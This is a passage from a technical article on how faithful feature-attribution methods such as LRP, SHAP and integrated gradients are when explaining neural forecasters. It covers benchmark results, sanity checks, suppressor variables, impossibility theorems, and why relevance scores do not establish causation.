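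Ismail and colleagues score time steps and features separately. They first mask each time step and measure how much the whole relevance map changes. They then mask individual features, but only at the important steps, and multiply the two results. This raised the gradient method's combined score for precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 on one task, and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another, where the signal moved. The gain is useful, but many errors remain and the calculation takes much longer.

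Turbé and colleagues tested six methods on a synthetic dataset, engine-noise recordings and electrocardiograms (ECGs). The figures below are for the ECGs and measure how strongly the predicted probability fell as the researchers corrupted the most relevant time steps, so higher is better.

| Method | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
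| Integrated gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random ranking | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

The LSTM here processes the series in both directions. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of perturbed inputs, did no better than random in two of the three networks. Neither benchmark included LRP, so the results are a reason for caution about attribution on time series but don't measure how well LRP works. The most similar method in both benchmarks is DeepLIFT, which also works backwards through the layers but passes back differences from a reference.

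Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the scores gave each time step's correct share of the prediction. They compared the fraction of positive relevance in the corrupted steps with the fall in probability that the corruption caused. None of the six methods showed the expected relationship between the two. A time step with a score of 0.1 usually mattered more than one with 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for 10 per cent of a prediction of 1. This is a reason to test LRP's percentages as well as its ranking, even when its scores sum exactly to the forecast.

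Average results can also hide cases in which an explanation fails. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore measures how much the fall in score varies across individual series, as well as its average. An analyst could do the same with a set of storms.

Most of these tests use classifiers, whose accuracy changes only when the predicted category changes. A numerical forecast changes with almost every deletion, so relevance scores can be compared more finely with the size and sign of each change. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020) proposes two evaluation measures for forecasting models and notes that researchers had hardly studied local explanations for time series.

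### A ranking for climate data

*Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) includes LRP in a comparison of explanation methods. The comparison uses two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, that each receive a simulated map of annual mean temperature and predict its decade.

The researchers measured faithfulness in two ways. In the first, called ROAD, they deleted up to half the pixels in order of relevance and recorded how often the predicted decade stayed the same. In the second, they deleted random groups of pixels and correlated the sum of each group's relevance scores with the change in the output. They converted each result to a skill score, on which 0 means no better than a random explanation and 1 is perfect.

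In the fully connected network, the highest skill scores, up to 0.6, came from LRP-0, gradient times input and integrated gradients. LRP-alpha-beta reached at most 0.42. The gradient and its smoothed versions, which give sensitivities rather than contributions, scored lower, with negative skill on the second measure.

In the convolutional network, composite LRP was less faithful than the other leading attribution methods, although it had performed best in Mamalakis and colleagues' test with circles and squares. Bommer and colleagues attribute its lower faithfulness to a trade-off in which composite LRP loses some evidence but produces a simpler and more stable map.

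Bommer and colleagues also measured how concise the explanations were, how much relevance fell in an expected region, and how the explanations responded to random changes in the network. A method can do well on one property and badly on another. All methods placed little relevance in the chosen part of the North Atlantic, but the network may not have relied on that region. They recommend deciding which properties matter for the task before comparing methods. For the fully connected network, they would choose LRP-0 and add a gradient-based method, because LRP-0 responded less strongly to changes in the network's weights.

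### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested explanations by changing the network instead of the input. They replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so its explanations should change. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps afterwards. These maps may look sensible because they follow edges in the image, but they cannot explain a decision that depends on the randomised layers.

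Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same failure in several forms of LRP and explained why it occurs. Under the alpha 1, beta 0 rule, each layer divides relevance in fractions that are never negative. The explanation of a neuron in a higher layer is therefore a weighted average of the explanations of the neurons below it. Repeated averaging makes the explanations more alike.

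In the running example at (2, 1, 1), the rule divides the first hidden neuron's relevance among the inputs in shares of 67, 33 and 0 per cent, and the second's in shares of 67, 0 and 33 per cent. Suppose that further layers of two neurons lie above them. In each of these layers, neuron A passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 per cent to the second, while neuron B passes 40 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second.

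| Layers added | Shares from A: x1, x2, x3 | Shares from B: x1, x2, x3 | Difference in x2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7, 33.3, 0 | 66.7, 0, 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 66.7, 23.3, 10.0 | 66.7, 13.3, 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 66.7, 20.3, 13.0 | 66.7, 17.3, 16.0 | 3.0 |

After five added layers, the difference is less than 0.1 percentage points, so the inputs receive nearly the same shares of relevance whether the output depends on A or B. The output can still change the total relevance or its sign, but not the pattern across the inputs.

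Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The proof requires some conditions that fully connected layers meet. Where convolutions cover small, separate patches, the patterns may become fixed only within each patch.

They confirmed the effect with 200 images by starting the backward pass from random relevance and measuring whether the results pointed in the same direction. In one large image network, the alpha 1, beta 0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical, although the picture contained both animals. The effect depends on the rule:

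| Rule | Finding of Sixt and colleagues |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Exempt in ReLU networks, where it equals gradient times input |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | Covered by the proof |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, including its w² and z^B rules | Covered by the proof |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | No proof, but the same failure in tests |
| Alpha 5, beta 4 | Weaker effect in one large network, considerable in another |
| Composite of LRP-0 and LRP-alpha-beta | No convergence in the upper LRP-0 layers, but convergence in the layers below |

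The abstract refers to LRP without these distinctions, so readers can easily mistake it for a rejection of the whole method. LRP-epsilon with a small ε stays close to LRP-0. Sixt and colleagues did not examine LRP-gamma, but above the input layer it approaches the alpha 1, beta 0 rule as γ grows, so there is the same reason to doubt it when γ is large.

The problem can affect networks with several forecast outputs. An alpha 1, beta 0 chart for next month's return could look almost the same as one for next year's, even if the network uses different inputs for each. The problem can also affect recurrent networks, because explaining a forecast from a 24-month series means passing relevance back through up to 24 steps.

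Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They showed that noisy, uninformative maps can easily score well because the test only requires explanations to change. They also argued that a faithful explanation should keep part of its old pattern when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact and their neurons with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the new output. They considered the test unsuitable for ranking methods, and its rankings differ from those of deletion tests.

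These objections weaken the case for choosing a method by its randomisation score. For example, Bommer and colleagues found that gradient methods scored better than attribution methods, but that does not make gradients better explanations of a forecast's level. The objections do not undermine the proof, which follows from the propagation rule and does not involve randomised weights. They also do not explain why the cat and the spaniel have the same map in an intact network.

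*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps represent the input information that takes part in the decision and are not scores of the inputs. On this reading, an unchanged map can still be useful for locating a pattern, but it would not support a statement that momentum added 2 points to a forecast.

### Small changes and altered networks

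Explanations can also change when the forecast hardly does. In the running example, moving x3 from 1.99 to 2.01 switches off the first hidden neuron when the other two inputs are 1:

| Inputs | Forecast | LRP-0 scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1.99) | −1.97 | 1, 3, −5.97 |
| (1, 1, 2.01) | −2.01 | −1, 1, −2.01 |

The forecast falls by 0.04, but the score of x1 changes sign and the score of x3 shrinks by two thirds. LRP-0 describes the network correctly in both rows, since the network's sensitivities do change at that point. But if x3 is uncertain by 0.02, an analyst has no good reason to report that x1 raised the forecast. Recomputing the scores for inputs within their measurement error would show that the sign of x1's score can change.

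Bommer and colleagues measured this kind of stability by adding small random noise to their temperature maps. In the fully connected network, all explanation methods had similar skill scores, between 0.85 and 0.93. Scores varied more in the convolutional network, where composite LRP was the most stable. According to Ismail and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) instead searched deliberately for input changes that altered the explanation but not the prediction, and found them.

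Someone can also alter the network without changing any forecast. In the running example, they could add two hidden neurons that both equal ReLU(x3) and have output weights of 5 and −5, so that their contributions cancel for every input. At (2, 1, 1), the LRP-0 scores remain 2, 3 and −3, but the scores under alpha 1, beta 0 change from 1.33, 0.67 and 0 to 0.59, 0.30 and 1.11. The input x3 moves from last to first because the rule includes the new positive contribution and ignores the negative one that cancels it. A developer could use such neurons to make a network appear to rely on an input, and testing the forecasts alone would not detect them.

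## What relevance cannot establish about dependence and cause

Relevance scores can describe a network correctly and still mislead readers about the data or the world. In a chart of these scores, a long bar for momentum suggests that momentum is related to returns, and a missing bar for leverage suggests that leverage carries no information. Readers also use these charts to judge how a forecast would respond to a change, or what causes returns. Simple forecasting examples with known answers show where these inferences fail.

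### Relevant inputs that are unrelated to the outcome

Suppose last month's return on a share, x1, is the sum of news about the company, s, and the movement of the whole market, n. A second input, x2, is the market movement alone. The news and the market movement are independent, and the outcome equals s:

x1 = s + n

x2 = n

outcome = s

The forecaster x1 − x2 is perfect, because subtracting n leaves s. Yet x2 is unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because it improves the forecast by removing noise from another input. Haufe and colleagues used this example in 2014 to warn against reading too much into the weights of linear models, and the warning applies to relevance too:

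| s | n | Inputs (x1, x2) | Forecast | LRP-0 scores | Alpha 1, beta 0 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (4, 3) | 1 | 4, −3 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | −3 | (−2, −3) | 1 | −2, 3 | 0, 1 |

LRP-0 gives x2 relevance whenever the market has moved. In the second row, alpha 1, beta 0 assigns the entire forecast to x2.

The LRP-0 scores correctly describe the forecaster, which does use x2. Raising x2 by one lowers the forecast by one. If s and n have equal variance, a forecaster retrained without x2 explains only 50 per cent of the variance in the outcome instead of all of it. Once x1 is known, x2 is also informative, because a return of 4 is a better sign for a company when the market was flat than when it rose by 3. But it would be wrong to conclude from the scores that outcomes tend to be higher or lower when x2 is high.

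Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) generalised the example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. In their version, the outcome is a class coded 1 or −1, the first input is the outcome plus noise, and the second input, the suppressor, is noise alone. If the two noises have standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and a correlation of c, the weights of the best classifier are in the ratio 1 to −c·σ1/σ2. The suppressor has a weight of zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. In one of the paper's settings, the correlation is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5. The ratio is then 1 to −1.01, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the informative input.

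The researchers then derived the scores that various explanation methods would give. They count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. The gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and deletion tests all violate this criterion by assigning importance to the suppressor. In the setting above, their formulas imply that removing the suppressor raises the mean squared error by 0.25, compared with 1.02 for the informative input. A deletion test can confirm that a network uses an input without revealing that the input is a suppressor.

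LRP's scores depend on the root point. The paper uses the deep Taylor formula, which scores each input by its weight times its distance from the root point. LRP-0 corresponds to a root point of (0, 0), which gives scores of 4 and −3 in the first row of the table. If the root point is the noise, (3, 3), the distances are 1 and 0, so the first input scores 1 and the suppressor scores 0. PatternAttribution, the method of Kindermans and colleagues, estimates such a root point from the covariance between the inputs and the outcome. LRP can therefore give a suppressor zero relevance in a linear model, but only by using information from the data that the network's weights do not contain. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study by the same group, found that LRP and deep Taylor decomposition failed to reject suppressors.

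Whether this is a fault in LRP depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone looking for variables associated with returns would want x2 to score zero, but someone auditing the forecaster would want it to have a nonzero score, because an error in the market data would affect every forecast. The analysis covers only a linear model with two inputs, and Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice, and the frequency may differ considerably between fields.

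Averaging signed relevance over cases with high forecasts can bring the suppressor's mean score to zero. If s and n are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the top fifth of forecasts have an average s of 1.40 and an average n of 0. The mean signed scores are then 1.40 for x1 and 0 for x2. The mean absolute score of x2 is still 0.80, so a chart of absolute relevance would show a substantial bar for it.

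Evidence that an input is associated with the outcome has to come from outcome data. An analyst can plot each input against the later return without using the network. A relevant input that shows no relation to the outcome may be a suppressor or may matter only in combination with other inputs.

### Inputs without relevance that carry information

The opposite inference, that an input with no relevance carries no information, fails when inputs duplicate one another. Suppose two data providers report the same ratio for every company, so x1 always equals x2, and the outcome equals that ratio. Many forecasters are then perfect. For a company with a ratio of 3, four of them give:

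| Forecaster | Forecast | LRP-0 score of x1 | LRP-0 score of x2 | Forecast if x2 alone became 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| x2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 6 |

The four forecasters agree whenever the inputs are equal, so past accuracy cannot distinguish them. LRP-0 describes each one correctly. The zero in the first row means that this forecaster ignores x2, although x2 alone is enough for a perfect forecast. The difference matters because the forecasts would no longer agree if the second provider's data feed failed, as the last column shows.

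The starting weights can decide which of these forecasters training produces. Take a linear forecaster, w1·x1 + w2·x2, and train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. Because the inputs are equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount. Their difference, d = w1 − w2, therefore never changes, and training only brings their sum to 1. The final weights are:

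w1 = (1 + d)/2

w2 = (1 − d)/2

Starting weights of 0.4 and −0.2 lead to final weights of 0.8 and 0.2, whereas starting weights of −0.3 and 0.5 lead to 0.1 and 0.9. For the company with a ratio of 3, x1 has a relevance of 2.4 in the first forecaster and 0.3 in the second. A penalty on the squares of the weights would push them towards an equal split, but that split would come from the penalty, not the data.

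Real inputs are seldom exact duplicates, but strong correlation has a similar effect, as Krell and colleagues found when they trained several networks on the same climate task. Different ways of using the inputs can forecast equally well, and a chart from one network shows only one of them. As with averaged scores, retraining the network shows how much the chart depends on the starting weights. The low relevance of company size in the deep factor model, for example, could mean that size was of little use for predicting returns or that other descriptors carried the same information.

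The total for the pair is again more stable than the separate scores, since it is 3 in all four rows of the table. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with a proof that scores for single features cannot represent some extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can. However, a group score does not show which provider's data the forecaster would be worse off without.

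To find out whether an input carries information, an analyst has to retrain the model with different sets of inputs. Two versions of this test answer different questions:

| Input | Variance explained using it alone, per cent | Variance lost by retraining without it, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The suppressor x2 | 0 | 50 |
| The duplicate x2 | 100 | 0 |

Unlike the suppressor, which is useless alone but irreplaceable, a duplicated input is useful alone but can be replaced by its copy. Dropping the duplicates one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, and the dependence shows only when both are removed. The same is true of the saturated network, except that here the redundancy is in the data.

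### How the forecast would change

Momentum can have a positive relevance score even when raising it would lower the forecast. Suppose the forecast is −2·x, where x is momentum. At x = −1, the forecast and the LRP-0 score are both 2, but raising x lowers the forecast. Such opposite signs are common with standardised inputs, which are often negative. For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, dividing the score by the input's value recovers the forecast's sensitivity to that input.

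Some other attribution methods do not allow such a correction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- The method is complete, which means that the scores always sum to the forecast minus the reference forecast. If there are several reference inputs, the reference forecast is their average.
- The method is linear in the following sense. If the forecast is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

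Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both properties. The proof also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that some reference values lie outside the range of changes in question. It further assumes that the class of possible models includes models that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

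Suppose someone sees only an input's score and has to guess which of two ways a network's forecast responds near the case, such as rising or falling with the input. The theorem states that, under these assumptions, no method of guessing can beat chance across all the networks, whichever two responses are chosen. If a method recognises every rising network with a probability of at least 90 per cent, there is a falling network that it recognises at most 10 per cent of the time.

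The proof constructs networks that behave differently near the case but have the same score. Two networks with one input show the idea for a case at x = 1 and a reference of zero:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 1.5·x − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.8)

| Network | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at 1 | Forecast at 1.1 | Integrated gradients or Shapley value | LRP-0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |

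Network B's forecast rises to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls. Any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both networks, because both forecasts are 1 higher than at the reference. The shape of B's curve between the reference and the case affects whether the forecast is rising or falling at the case, but not the score.

LRP-0 can distinguish A from B because it is not complete in networks with biases. In network B, the bias inside the ReLU receives a relevance of 2, which leaves −1 for the input. Without biases, LRP-0 is complete relative to an all-zero reference, but the richness assumption fails. Doubling every input of a bias-free ReLU network doubles its forecast, so the network's behavior near a case cannot be chosen freely. The theorem therefore does not cover LRP-0 in either case.

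LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma and LRP-alpha-beta also fall outside the theorem, for a different reason. The theorem assumes that the forecasts, the reference and the case together determine the attribution, but the scores under these three rules also depend on how the network is built. Adding two neurons that cancel each other leaves every forecast unchanged but alters the scores under LRP-gamma, as it did under alpha 1, beta 0. Doubling a hidden neuron's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves every forecast unchanged, but it alters the scores under LRP-epsilon because ε is then smaller relative to the neuron's sum.

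The theorem therefore applies to none of the four main LRP rules, but this does not make them reliable guides to how a forecast would change. Alpha 1, beta 0 gave x3 a score of zero in the original running example, although the forecast is sensitive to x3. LRP-0 reflects only the slope at the case being explained. The network x − 3·ReLU(x − 1.1) has the same LRP-0 score as network A at x = 1. But if x rises to 1.5, this network's forecast falls to 0.3 while A's rises to 1.5. For an input change of any fixed size, there are networks with identical LRP-0 scores whose forecasts move in opposite directions.

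Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether their worst-case theorem matters for networks trained on real data, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starts, to similar accuracy. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They then checked whether the attributions could predict the direction of the output's response and identify the features with unusually large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient and two related methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments did not include LRP, but the gradient's results are the best guide to LRP-0 in a ReLU network, provided the analyst divides each score by the input's value.

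The theorem also allows some narrower questions to be answered. The same paper proves that the gradient always shows whether an output responds to a small enough change. In a linear model, all the methods tested recover the response to changes of any size.

For larger changes, the analyst can query the network directly. One forward pass shows what the forecast would be with higher momentum. With 16 inputs, trying ten alternative values of each takes 160 passes, and trying all combinations of ten values for every pair takes 12,000. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random queries will detect any effect above a given size if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of queries needed grows quickly when many inputs change together. In their example with ten features, detecting an effect with more than 90 per cent probability takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. As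 in a deletion test, the altered inputs also have to be realistic.

### Contributions and causes

Changing an input and running the network again shows what happens to the forecast. It does not show what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the same thing in the world. A network may use an input for several reasons:

| Why the input helps the forecast | Example | Does changing the input change the forecast? | Does it change the outcome? |
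|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the outcome | Rainfall and river flow | Yes | Yes |
| It shares a cause with the outcome | A barometer reading and a storm | Yes | No |
| It is an effect of the outcome | A symptom and the illness behind it | Yes | No |
| It is a suppressor | The market's return and news about one company | Yes | No |

The relevance scores could be the same in all four rows. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the symptom can change the output of a model that detects the condition, but the person still has the condition. The paper concludes that methods that cannot distinguish suppressors from other inputs cannot answer causal questions.

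A cause can also receive no relevance. Heavy rain in the hills raises the river at an upstream gauge, and the water then floods a town. A network that receives the gauge reading may gain nothing from rainfall data and ignore it, so the rainfall input gets no relevance even though the rain caused the flood.

Economic writing can easily blur the difference between a contribution to an estimate and a cause. *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, estimates trend inflation, the persistent part of inflation, in the United States. Neural networks turn 122 economic indicators into monthly movements of the trend, and Shapley values divide each movement among groups of indicators. The labour market accounts for 41 to 52 per cent of the rise in the current trend between January 2019 and its peak. The trends rose by 4.9 to 5.6 percentage points, of which energy, commodity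 and other prices together account for no more than 0.7 points. The paper's summary says that the decompositions "show what drove this rise".

This accurately describes the model. The indicators move the estimated trend by construction, so labour-market data did drive the estimate. But a central bank choosing a policy wants to know whether the tight labour market itself raised inflation. If a surge in spending had instead raised both employment and prices, a network could still forecast inflation well from employment, and the Shapley values would attribute the rise in inflation to employment. A hiring programme that increased employment without increasing spending might then leave inflation unchanged. The summary notes that the result is consistent with the view at the time that a tight labour market was raising inflation, but this agreement is weak support because the network's estimate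 and the commentators' view may rest on the same correlation.

Another result also calls for caution about a causal reading. The paper estimates a forward-looking trend, the level that best predicts inflation over the next year. Relevance scores from one network design attribute the trend's rise mainly to the recovery of activity and the labour market, while those from another attribute it mainly to the surge in money and credit in 2020. Each attribution can be correct for its own network, but the two suggest different histories of the inflation. Montes-Galdón treats the disagreement as model uncertainty, which is sensible when many of the 122 indicators probably move together.

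The second is that the model learned from 2021 that rising inflation followed a tight labour market, a link that proved weaker in 2022. Causal effects can weaken too, so this does not rule out a role for the labour market. But the Shapley values for 2021 could not show whether the link would last. The model was still useful for forecasting. In early 2021 its forward-looking trend indicated inflation of close to 4 per cent over the next year. Professional forecasters expected 2.0 per cent, and actual inflation was 7.3 per cent.

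Lane (2026), in *Analytical perspectives on energy supply shocks*, describes a causal design from the same central bank, whose staff estimated a statistical model to isolate oil-supply shocks with geopolitical origins. A shock that raises the oil price by 10 per cent lowers euro-area economic growth by an estimated 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points in each of the next three years. Oil-price increases caused by strong demand, by contrast, typically accompany faster global growth. *Persistent and transitory inflation in the euro area*, a Bank of England working paper by Pinilla-Torremocha, also studies the euro area's inflation surge in terms of global and domestic shocks.

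A model that forecasts growth from the oil price alone cannot distinguish price increases caused by supply shocks from those caused by demand shocks. Its relevance score for the oil price would reflect the mix of both in its training data. Separating them requires assumptions about which events were supply shocks. These assumptions can be wrong, but other economists can examine and dispute them.

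An investor may not need causal evidence, because a stable association is enough to forecast returns, but a company's board needs it to judge whether cutting debt would raise the share price. A rule that forced some companies to cut their debt and left similar companies alone would provide better evidence than the relevance of leverage.
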